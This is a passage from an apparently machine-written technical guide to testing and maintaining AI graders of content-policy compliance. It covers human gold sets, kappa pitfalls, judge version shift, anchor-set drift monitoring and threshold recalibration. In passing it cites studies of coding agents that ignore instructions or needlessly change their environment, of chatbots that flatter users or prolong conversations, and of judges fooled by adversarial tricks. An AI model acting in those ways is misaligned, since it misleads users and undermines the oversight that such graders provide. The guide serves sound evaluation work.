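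Repaired judges also need retesting. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers fine-tuned judges on the tricks that had fooled them. Wrong acceptances during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, but a new search found tricks that worked on the repaired judges 9–31% of the time.

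## Measuring agreement with human labels

To calculate its grader's recall and precision, the bank needs replies whose correct verdicts it already knows. A gold set is a collection of items that people have labelled carefully for this purpose. The bank could build one as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recent replies. Add replies that test each clause and exception, such as quoted threats, and replies on which the deterministic checks and the model disagree. Record how each reply came into the set.
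2. Train at least two people to apply the written policy, using practice replies that do not count towards the results.
3. Have them label every reply independently. They should see what the grader sees, including the customer's message, but not the grader's verdict. They answer each proposition separately, may answer "cannot tell", and note the words that decided the matter.
4. Measure how often they agree. Then have them discuss their disagreements, and let the policy's owner settle the rest. Keep the original labels as well as the final ones.
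5. Split the set in two. Use one part to adjust the grader and leave the other unseen until the final test, with near-identical replies in the same part.
6. Report results for each clause and each component of the grader, as well as overall.

If 1% of replies broke the policy, a random sample of 500 would include about five violations. Even 50 violations would give only a rough estimate of the grader's recall. If the grader finds 30 of 50, its true recall could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. If it finds 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53–67%.

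The unseen part guards against the inflated results that can come from tuning and testing on the same items, as with OpenAI's 518 labelled answers. Once the builder has used the grader's errors on those replies to fix it, they no longer count as unseen and belong with the tuning data, or in an anchor set for tracking later changes.

Labellers should apply the policy as written, not their own sense of what is harmful. Large platforms already require this of frontline reviewers. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the policies written for these reviewers as "black and white codes" that leave as little as possible to personal judgement.

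### Cohen's kappa and the base rate

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same verdict. Like accuracy, it is high almost automatically when violations are rare. Cohen's kappa, which can compare two people or a person and a grader, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the human labeler would match if each flagged as many items as before but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

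Suppose people mark 50 of 1,000 replies as violations. The grader also flags 50, and 30 of them are the same replies:

| | People: violation | People: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: violation | 30 | 20 |
| Grader: compliant | 20 | 930 |

They agree on 960 of the 1,000 replies, or 96%. By chance, both would flag 0.25% of the replies (5% × 5%) and both would pass 90.25% (95% × 95%), so they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58.

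This grader has 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 20 in 950, or 2.1%. Now give it 10,000 replies that also contain 50 violations. It again finds 30, but it wrongly flags about 209 compliant replies. Agreement rises to 97.7%, while kappa falls to 0.20. The same calculation for other base rates gives:

| Base rate | Agreement | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97.7% | 13% | 0.20 |
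| 5% | 96.0% | 60% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 90.3% | 88% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 78.9% | 97% | 0.58 |

Every row uses the same grader. On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.20 counts as "slight" agreement and 0.66 as "substantial", so a builder could raise the grader's rating by three levels just by choosing a different sample.

A kappa means little without the base rate, recall and precision. The most useful figures to publish are the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, because a reader can calculate the others from them. The report should also give the kappa between the human labellers on the same items, and the base rate in live traffic if it differs from the sample's.

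### A negative kappa with 92.5% agreement

The effect of rare violations is easy to see in a study of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, sampled 200 records of such agents at work. Three people labelled each record for four kinds of misbehaviour, and the majority decided the label. Language-model judges then answered the same questions:

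| Misbehaviour | Gemini 3 Flash: agreement (kappa) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the wrong files, or too few | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) |
| Failed to follow the instructions | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) |
| Changed its environment needlessly | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) |
| Wasted computing resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) |

Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas in the last two rows largely to the rarity of those violations, which pushes chance agreement close to 100%. Their arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the judges are reliable. With 15 disagreements in 200 records and so few violations, kappa can fall below zero only if Gemini and the people flagged no records in common. The figures would fit 14 records flagged by only one side and one flagged by only the other. If the people flagged the 14, Gemini missed every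 violation. If they flagged the one, the sample hardly tested whether Gemini could find violations. Kappa and raw agreement are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the counts of records flagged by both, by only Gemini, by only the people, and by neither.

The first row shows why kappa is useful. Sonnet reached 85% agreement, but Gemini's figures suggest that a judge giving the same answer for every record would have scored about as well.

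### Correcting for an enriched sample

Adding violations and disputed items to a gold set makes it more informative, but the raw percentages no longer describe live traffic. Weighting each labelled item by the number of live items it represents corrects this.

Take the invented stream of 100,000 items from the earlier sections, in which the deterministic check has 60% recall and the model adjudicator 90%. Suppose the bank labels 100 items from each combination of their verdicts and finds about as many violations as it should expect:

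| Flagged by | Items in stream | Violations in 100 labelled | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 542 | 100 | 5.42 | 542 |
| Check only | 157 | 38 | 1.57 | 60 |
| Model only | 2,338 | 15 | 23.38 | 351 |
| Neither | 96,963 | 0 | 969.63 | 0 |

The raw sample contains 153 violations. The check flagged 138 of them and the model flagged 115, so their unweighted recall is 90% and 75%, which ranks them in the wrong order. With the weights, the estimates are 63% for the check and 94% for the model, close to the true values.

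Both estimates are a little high because the last row contains 40 violations that the sample missed. If the bank had found one of them, it would have counted as 970 violations and roughly halved both recall estimates. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go to the items that neither grader flags. If a sample of 1,000 of these items contained no violations, the bank could be fairly confident that the whole group held fewer than about 290, which would put the combined recall of the two graders at 77% or more.

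If the bank instead adds known violations from old complaints to the set, it can measure recall and the false-positive rate separately and recalculate precision at the live base rate. But this assumes that the old violations are as hard to detect as the ones nobody reported, which is doubtful.

### How closely models match people

Some recent studies report that models agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Six people labelled 90 chatbot replies, with two people labelling each reply. Kappa was 0.76 between the people and 0.71 between them and the judge, Claude Opus 4.6. But 0.71 is an average, and on one batch of 30 replies the judge's kappa was 0.77 with one person and 0.43 with the other.

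A second round covered 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine requirements. These are some of the results, with kappa in brackets:

| Violation | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | GPT-5.4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the nine | 86.7% (0.73) | 82.2% (0.65) | 79.4% (0.59) | 71.7% (0.44) |
| Invents a personal life | 95.0% (0.90) | 97.5% (0.95) | 87.5% (0.75) | 92.5% (0.85) |
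| Flatters the user | 90.0% (0.76) | 70.0% (0.44) | 65.0% (0.33) | 65.0% (0.38) |
| Imitates human speech | 75.0% (0.47) | 82.5% (0.65) | 82.5% (0.62) | 62.5% (0.30) |
| Tries to prolong the conversation | 95.0% (0.90) | 82.5% (0.66) | 77.5% (0.55) | 57.5% (0.18) |

On flattery, the people mostly agreed with each other and all three models did much worse, so the models are the likely problem. On imitating human speech, the people often disagreed, which suggests the problem is the requirement. With 20 replies in each row, one reply changes the human agreement by five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 also had an advantage, because Huang and colleagues had revised the instructions until its verdicts matched their own reading of each requirement.

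The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically but gave different estimates of how often each one broke the rules. Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate was 28.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and 41.2% with GPT-5.4. A judge can therefore be adequate for comparing models but unreliable for deciding whether a model meets a fixed standard.

Differences between clauses are even larger in a study of chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, collected 64 replies to 16 messages based on published case descriptions. Two people with guidance from clinicians but no clinical training answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. Their answers had a kappa of 0.80, and they then agreed on a final label wherever they had differed.

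The majority vote of a three-model panel agreed with these labels at an overall kappa of 0.74. Kappa ranged from 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help to 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. The panel did no better than the best single model in it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.75. This fits Kohli's finding that models tend to make the same mistakes.

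The overall kappa can be misleading even as an average. Suppose two clauses have the same number of items, and people find violations in 90% of items under the first and 10% under the second. A grader that always answers "violation" to the first clause and "compliant" to the second, without reading the items, agrees with people 90% of the time. Its kappa is 0 on each clause but 0.8 on the two combined.

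A single weak category can also disappear into a decent total. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used an automated judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to sort chatbot replies into six types. One person labelled 105 of the replies without seeing the judge's answers. The overall kappa was 0.56, but the results by type were very uneven:

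| Type, according to the person | Judge agreed |
|---|---|
| Compliance (the chatbot did what the user asked) | 35 of 38 |
| Refusal | 18 of 21 |
| Clarification (it asked a question first) | 14 of 15 |
| Safe help (it limited its help or offered a safer alternative) | 5 of 27 |
| Source isolation (it treated outside text as data, not instructions) | 0 of 4 |

Even the 35 out of 38 overstates the judge's agreement with the person, because the judge also put 15 of the "safe help" replies under "compliance". When it answered "compliance", the person agreed at most 70% of the time. Three differently worded versions of the judge's prompt agreed with each other with an average kappa of 0.75, so checking its consistency would not have revealed this problem.

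*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. The test used 1,500 videos in three categories, 55% of them risky. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, while the reviewers scored 0.98. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 98% of the risky videos, slightly more than the reviewers' 97%, but its precision was 84%, compared with their 98%. GPT-4o found only 64% of the videos about death, injury and military conflict.

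The comparison favours the reviewers, since their own labels served as the answer key and a senior colleague scored their work by checking a sample. It also favours the models in one respect, because if only 5% of the videos had been risky, the same error rates would have put Gemini's precision below 20%. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The models were already cheaper, at $28 for a version of Gemini that matched the best F1 score, compared with $974 for the reviewers.

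### Rules, model and hybrid on the same labels

None of these studies measures how much a hybrid improves on rules alone or a model alone, the comparison that matters most to someone choosing a design. That would require testing all three against the same human labels for a written content policy. A search found no such study.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) uses human-reviewed labels to evaluate a filter limited to visible content, a check with access to the surrounding records, and an agent with the policy in its prompt. This comes fairly close to comparing kinds of grader, but it is more a comparison of ways to guard an agent.

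Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, tested deterministic checks alone. Across three benchmarks, the checks detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the others. On two of the benchmarks, the labels came from a vote of three language models. On one of these, the vote matched two people's agreed labels in only 24 of 30 runs. At that rate, about 12 of that benchmark's 60 labels would be wrong, which is more than the eight runs the models marked as violations. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be correct.

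The bank can run the missing comparison on its own gold set without any extra labelling. It only has to store each component's verdict on every reply, then score the checks, the model and the combination separately. Only the replies on which two graders differ show which grader is better, so the bank has most reason to label those carefully.

### When people disagree

Two trained people can label the same reply differently because one of them made a mistake, because the policy is unclear, or because they interpret the policy the same way but hold different values. Suppose the bank's assistant writes, "If you do not pay by Friday, we will begin court proceedings." A labeller who overlooked the sentence will probably change the label on a second look. If both labellers noticed the sentence but only one thinks a lawful warning can be "threatening language", clause (c) is unclear. The policy's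 owner can clarify it by adding a sentence, after which the labellers should agree.

People may disagree about whether a reply is respectful, however carefully the owner words the rule requiring it. The bank then has to decide whose judgement counts, or keep both labels and report how well the grader matches each. Recording only the majority's answer would hide the disagreement in a two-to-one split.

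The notes that labellers make in step 3 help to identify the cause of a disagreement. Majumdar and colleagues saw the same with models. When two models disagreed about whether a Bluesky post was rude, one more often cited the policy's definition of rudeness and the other its exceptions, so anyone revising the policy would know to start with those parts. Lu and colleagues similarly separated cases in which the policy itself allowed incompatible readings from disputes about what a rule covered or what outcome followed.

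Disagreements between a judge and a human labeller often have more than one cause. With AI assistance, Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the 22 "safe help" replies that their judge had labelled differently from the person. By the written definitions, the person seems to have been right about 12 and wrong about seven. The other three depended on the user's request, which neither the person nor the judge had seen. Treating the human labels as the truth would have counted all 22 as the judge's errors.

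Human labels also miss violations. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) tested a model on 11 applications with known exceptions to a lender's policy. The model missed two of these exceptions, but it also found real ones, such as missing collateral, that nobody had marked. At Zefr, a human reviewer did not flag a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, but all six models correctly did. The models could also all be wrong, as when they all classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug-related.

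High agreement between people is good evidence that a policy is clear enough to test a grader against. In *PROBE*, the two labellers differed on only one of 208 items, so Mishra and colleagues could not blame a vague policy for their judge's poor results. The judge's counts give a kappa of about 0.08, and on one policy that the researchers rated critical, every violation it flagged was false. But both labellers co-wrote the paper, and may have shared an understanding of the policies that outsiders would not get from reading them.

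Agreement with the majority still does not prove that anyone applied the policy correctly. Suppose all the bank's labellers allow the assistant to repeat a customer's own card number because the exception seems sensible. A model that makes the same exception will match their labels on those cases, but both will have misapplied clause (a).

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with past Reddit moderation decisions and with the written rules. When moderators had removed an item that the model would have left up, the study classed the model's verdict as defensible under the rules about 80% of the time. In about 6% of cases, the model matched the moderators but the rules did not support the decision. Deciding what is defensible also takes judgement, so the exact figures need the same human checking as any other grader's. Even so, they suggest that past decisions are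 a poor substitute for fresh labels made under the policy.

Labellers and the model can agree and both be wrong, so the policy's owner should review some of the replies on which everyone agrees as well as the disputed ones. The gold set should also include replies written to have a clear answer under the policy, such as one that breaks it by repeating the customer's own card number. If the labellers and the model both pass that reply, they have made the same mistake.

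## Keeping verdicts stable when models, rules and policies change

Suppose the bank's grader flagged 2.0% of the assistant's replies last month and 3.5% this month. The replies may have changed, perhaps because a new scam has more customers asking about threats. The bank may have changed its policy. A deterministic check may have gone stale, meaning that the facts it relies on have changed but its code has not. Or someone, possibly an outside supplier, may have replaced the grading model. Version shift is a change in verdicts that comes from replacing the model while the policy and prompt stay the same.

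An anchor set, which is a fixed set of items that the bank regrades whenever the grader changes, helps separate these causes. Suppose the bank kept last month's replies, and this month's grader flags 3.1% of them. The replies are the same, so the grader accounts for 1.1 points of the rise, and the other 0.4 points come from the new replies. If the policy and the model changed on the same day, the bank can run the old model with the new policy to see how much each contributed.

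| Cause | Verdicts on the anchor set | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Content changed | Stay the same | Label a fresh sample and compare the base rates |
| Policy changed | Change on the clauses concerned | Run one model with both policies |
| Check went stale | Usually stay the same | Label a fresh sample and count the check's errors |
| Model replaced | May change on any clause that uses the model | Run both models with one policy |

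A policy change also makes some of the anchors' human labels wrong, so people have to relabel the items under the affected clauses. They should keep the old labels for comparisons with earlier results. The bank also has to check that the model applies the new text, since models in the GMP benchmark often failed to apply changed rules.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the anchor set to monitor the judge continuously for changes. A language model judges a sample of a product's answers and, at regular intervals, re-scores an anchor set that people labelled beforehand. The anchors' text is fixed, so a decline in the product cannot affect them. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors moves, the judge must have changed.

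Checking that gap repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only if the test is run once. When Li ran such a test after every new score, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's method instead works like a series of bets that the gap has moved in a particular direction. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each anchor:

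new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × movement in that direction)

If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the wealth doesn't tend to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. Monitoring several criteria in both directions requires a higher threshold, such as 120 for three criteria.

A second set of bets tracks the product. The method attributes a problem to the judge if the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm or shortly after it, and to the product if only the product alarm sounds. Li swapped Gemini 3.1 Pro for Gemini 3.5 Flash without notifying the monitor, which correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 runs. The judge has to re-score anchors often enough for their alarm to sound in time. If the product and the judge get worse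 together, the method identifies only the judge, so the bank would still have to examine its assistant.

### Three ways a new model can differ

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether newer judges are harsher, as people who plan upgrades often assume. They compared three pairs of adjacent open-weight models, and fixed their methods and analysis before generating each stage's scores. The models scored 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had rated the soundness and identified flaws. Of these proposals, 48 served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

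Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of an item on each criterion, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is a general offset, and g converts the result to the scoring scale. A new version can change any of the last three:

- If b changes, the average moves but the order of the items stays the same. The remedy is to recalibrate.
- If w changes, some pairs of items swap places. Two items with the same old score can now have different scores, so no formula based on the old scores can reproduce the new ones. The remedy is to re-score the items or keep the old model.
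- If g flattens, different items get the same score and the judge loses resolution. No recalibration can separate them again, so the remedy is to withhold the new model.

The results below give changes in the average, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the new model is stricter. The fourth column gives the distance between the scores of clean and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations.

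| Change of model | Average, anchors | Average, other proposals | Clean–flawed distance | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen mainly became more lenient. Gemma's average barely changed on ordinary proposals, but the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. A stretched scale could explain that pattern, but not most of the change in individual proposals' scores. A straight-line formula, which could correct a stretched scale, accounted for less than 8% of the variation in those changes, and the ranking changed much more than it did between two runs of one version.

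The new version of Mistral lost resolution, giving 93% of the 300 non-anchor proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones, so the fault was in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model's scores did not collapse on a set of code reviews. A model can therefore work well on one task or prompt and fail on another, so it is worth auditing on the bank's own replies.

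The 59% figure overstates the effect of the upgrade, because two runs of the same version also pick different proposals. Zhang and Yang estimate that upgrading added 14 points for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma, so about 45 of Mistral's 59 points would have occurred without an upgrade. By this measure Gemma's upgrade was the most disruptive, although Gemma's average moved least on ordinary proposals.

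They also tested whether the new versions disagreed with the old ones because the new ones had more information. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal barely reduced the disagreement, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect as relevant ones. Adding background information to the prompt is therefore unlikely to make a new model reproduce the old one's verdicts.

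### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a cheap test to run before the new model judges anything important. It takes about 200 calls. For example, scoring 48 anchors twice with each version would take 192. The auditor then asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half the anchors have the same score, or is the distance between clean and flawed anchors less than 0.30 standard deviations? If so, do not deploy the new model.
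2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do? If so, re-score the items or keep the old model.
3. Do more than 10% of the anchors cross the threshold for a decision? If so, recalibrate on the anchors.

The order matters because a collapsed model can have a normal-looking average, and recalibrating it would hide the problem. Zhang and Yang set these limits after seeing much of their data, then tested them on two more pairs. For both pairs, the audit's recommendation was to recalibrate. In the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of anchors crossed the threshold, compared with 33% of the wider pool. Recalibration cut the wider pool's figure to 19%. The audit therefore seems better at identifying the kind of change than at measuring its size.

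Applying the limits also takes judgement. In the wider pool, the rankings for all three original pairs changed by more than the noise between runs, so a strict reading of the second question would require re-scoring for Qwen as well. These ranking changes matter if the bank uses scores to choose which replies to review first, but less if it only needs the average violation rate.

Yes-or-no verdicts need more anchors than graded scores do. If a new model changes 2% of the bank's verdicts, a random set of 50 anchors has a 36% chance of containing none of the changed ones. With 200 anchors, the chance falls to about 2%.

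### Evidence from essays and peer review

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Five changes of version moved the average in both directions:

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
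| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores fall by 133 points with no change in its students' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this drop on average, but the judges still disagreed with people about individual essays. Re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

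Correlation with human scores would not have revealed these differences in severity, since it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the same problem in reviews of machine-learning papers. Rankings of 57 papers by Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, but the shares the two versions rated for acceptance differed by 44 percentage points. On a random sample of 183 papers, the newer version's share was 52 percentage points lower, and it accepted no paper that the older version had rejected.

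Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help. With that information, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The bank is therefore unlikely to fix a shift by stating the usual violation rate in the prompt. Guo also removed the scores from each version's critiques and had both versions rate the critiques. The newer version's critiques alone lowered the acceptance share by 35 percentage points, so much of the change came from what the model wrote about a paper before it chose a score.

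Upgrading the judge model can also make no measurable difference to accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive MiniMax models as judges and found no statistically significant change in any of the nine comparisons.

### Evidence closer to content policies

Those studies graded proposals, essays, papers and general answers, not compliance with a content policy. The same kinds of change probably occur in policy grading, but their sizes may differ. A few studies come closer to the bank's task.

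In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) send a fixed set of Wikipedia texts on 421 topics to OpenAI's moderation service and several chatbots every two weeks. They found unannounced changes, such as GPT-4.1 refusing to repeat Israel-related text much more often in August 2025. Outsiders can use the texts as an anchor set to detect changes, but without human labels they can't tell whether a change was an improvement.

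A builder also needs to know how much verdicts vary when the model, rules and policy stay the same. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Claude Haiku changed 2.4% of its toxicity flags when it labelled the same comments again in a later batch. A new model that changes 3% of flags may therefore differ little from the old one.

Prompt wording can affect verdicts as much as the choice of model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet judge whether answers were harmful, using 12 versions of the prompt. The share judged harmful varied by up to 24.2 points, compared with 25.0 when the judging model varied too. The wording mattered most for copyright and made no difference for harassment, so a large change in one clause can be missed in an overall figure. The bank should therefore rerun the anchors after any edit to the prompt, as it would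 after a change of model.

### Perspective API: a grader that its users did not control

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a part of Google, that scores how "toxic" a text is. It launched in 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. News sites used it to moderate comments, and researchers used it to filter training data and evaluate language models.

Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a fixed version or a full list of changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring a well-known set of about 99,000 prompts. In the published scores, from 2020 or earlier, 21,744 prompts were above the usual toxicity threshold. In February 2023, 11,676 were above the same threshold.

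The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the models' old answers, 24 models changed rank, and one rose from 35th to 23rd. They recommend keeping a control set and re-scoring it whenever the benchmark adds a model. If the control set's scores have changed, they recommend re-scoring every earlier model.

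*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that new slurs and coded language justified retraining, but criticises the lack of version numbers and change logs. Without updates, a component slowly becomes outdated, but unannounced updates make old and new results incomparable. Dated versions let users decide when to give up comparability with old results for a more current component.

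Users of Perspective will soon have to replace it. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026 and will not offer direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes the closure as part of a wider move to language models for moderation. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare its successors with it. Anyone whose grader still depends on Perspective should use it to score their own anchor set before it closes, because afterwards they will be unable to run the old and new graders side by side.

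Other hosted services carry a similar risk. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's moderation service for its "omni-moderation-latest" setting, which lets the underlying model change. OpenAI's *Moderations* also lists a dated alternative, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26". The choice between the two matters to anyone who sets their own thresholds, because OpenAI has warned that policies based on the service's scores "may need recalibration over time".

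### Rules that age

Replacing the model in a hybrid grader doesn't change the deterministic checks, so the bank's card-number check should give exactly the same verdicts on the anchors before and after. If it doesn't, someone has changed the code or the way the software normalises text. A check can also go wrong when neither has changed.

SpamAssassin had a rule that added points to emails dated far in the future. Edo (2010) posted its pattern, `20[1-9][0-9]`, which matches every year from 2010 to 2099. On 1 January 2010 the rule began to match ordinary mail. O'Shea (2010), in *NOTICE*, told users that the rule could add up to 3.6 points toward the usual spam threshold of 5. A legitimate email that already had 1.5 points from other rules could then be classed as spam.

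According to Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010), the developers had known of the problem since November 2008 and had fixed the source code in June 2009. But they never sent the fix to users of version 3.2, as one of them admitted in Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 6269*. The new pattern began at 2020, and a reader commenting on LWN's *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin* (2010) pointed out that it "just introduces a 2020 bug".

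An anchor set of saved emails would not have caught this, because emails from 2009 would not have had later dates. The developers could have caught it by testing the rule on invented emails dated after 2009.

Changes in language are harder to anticipate. A phrase list for threats misses new slang without producing an error, and rules can also miss more as the models they grade improve, as happened with mathematics checkers. A hybrid can help reveal these misses because the builder can compare the list with the model adjudicator. Suppose the list used to catch 60% of the threats that the adjudicator found and now catches 40%. If the adjudicator is the same version, threats are probably being worded in ways the list doesn't cover. But the adjudicator may instead be flagging more harmless replies, so people should label some of the missed replies before anyone edits the list.

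The anchor set also becomes outdated, so the bank should regularly add recent replies to it. It should report results on the original items separately so that old and new results remain comparable.

### Thresholds that belong to the old model

A hybrid grader also contains numbers fitted to a particular model, such as the weights in a points system or the cut-offs in a cascade. These numbers can be wrong for the next model, even if that model is better.

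Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for classifiers that detect harmful prompts. Like the first stage of Google DeepMind's cascade, each classifier was a probe that read a language model's internal values. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

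In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the test where it fell, the probe's recall also dropped, from 74% of harmful prompts to 37%. In every test, the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a check of ranking quality would have missed the problem. Many of the updates turned a raw language model into a chatbot, which is a bigger change than most suppliers' updates. Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% without any new labels by re-scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and choosing a new threshold. Checking recall would still require labelled harmful prompts.

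The bank's cascade could fail in the same way. With the costs in the earlier example, it passes replies that have less than a 5% probability of containing a threat, blocks those above 80%, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Suppose the old model's scores are accurate probabilities. The new model ranks every reply identically but is overconfident, so that it squares the odds:

new odds = (old odds)²

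A reply with a true probability of 18% has odds of 0.22. The new model gives it odds of 0.048, or a probability of 4.6%, so it now passes without review. A reply with a true probability of 70% now scores 84%, so the software blocks it. The review band of 5% to 80% now covers only replies with true probabilities between about 19% and 67%. To send reviewers the same replies as before, the bank would have to move its cut-offs to about 0.3% and 94%.

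Some models produce almost no scores in the band. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one reasoning model's scores were at zero or one. If the bank installed such a model, its review queue would become almost empty, and the bank could easily mistake that for an improvement.

Weights have the same problem. In the earlier points system, the scam warning scored 2.4 points, below the threshold of 3, when the model gave it a probability of 0.1. If a new model gives it 0.3, it scores 3.2 and the bank blocks it, even though both models rate it as probably harmless.

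### A routine for replacing the model

1. Pin the current version. Use a dated model version where the supplier offers one, and save the prompt, settings, code, thresholds and weights with it. A model name alone does not identify a grader.

2. Run the old and new models side by side. Grade the anchors at least twice with each, then run the new model on live replies while the old one still makes the decisions. Count unreadable answers separately. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues could not tell how many apparent verdicts came from software that recorded "A" whenever it failed to read the first answer.

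3. Compare the verdicts by clause, proposition and item. Suppose the old model is right on 950 of 1,000 labelled replies and the new one on 960. It may have fixed 30 errors and introduced 20. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls the new errors "negative flips" and divides them by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 20 out of 950, or 2.1%. If all 20 are quoted threats, the new model has a serious problem with clause (c) despite its better total.

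4. Refit the thresholds and weights on one set of labelled replies and test the complete grader on another. If the new model has lost resolution, reject it instead. If the order has changed, read the replies that moved before deciding.

5. Switch over gradually and keep a way back. The old model must return with its own prompt, thresholds and weights, since it may work badly with the new ones. The bank should also test a fallback that does not depend on the same supplier, such as an open-weight model on its own computers. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, and all 12 of the study's routine test requests to it failed.

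## Records, explanations and appeals

When a supplier withdraws a model, the bank can no longer re-run the verdicts that the model gave, though a customer or an auditor may still question them. How much this matters depends on what they want to know, because people use "auditable" for at least four different things:

- *Reproducing* a verdict means running the grader again on the same item and getting the same result.
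- *Attributing* it means knowing which component decided it.
- *Explaining* it means knowing why that component gave the result it did.
- *Contesting* it means that the person affected can challenge it and get a wrong verdict changed.

A rule that blocked every reply with an odd number of letters would do very well on the first three and still be absurd.

| | Deterministic check | Trained classifier | Model adjudicator | Hybrid |
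|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Yes, with the same code and text | Usually, with the same model file | Not reliably | The code exactly, the model only from its saved answers |
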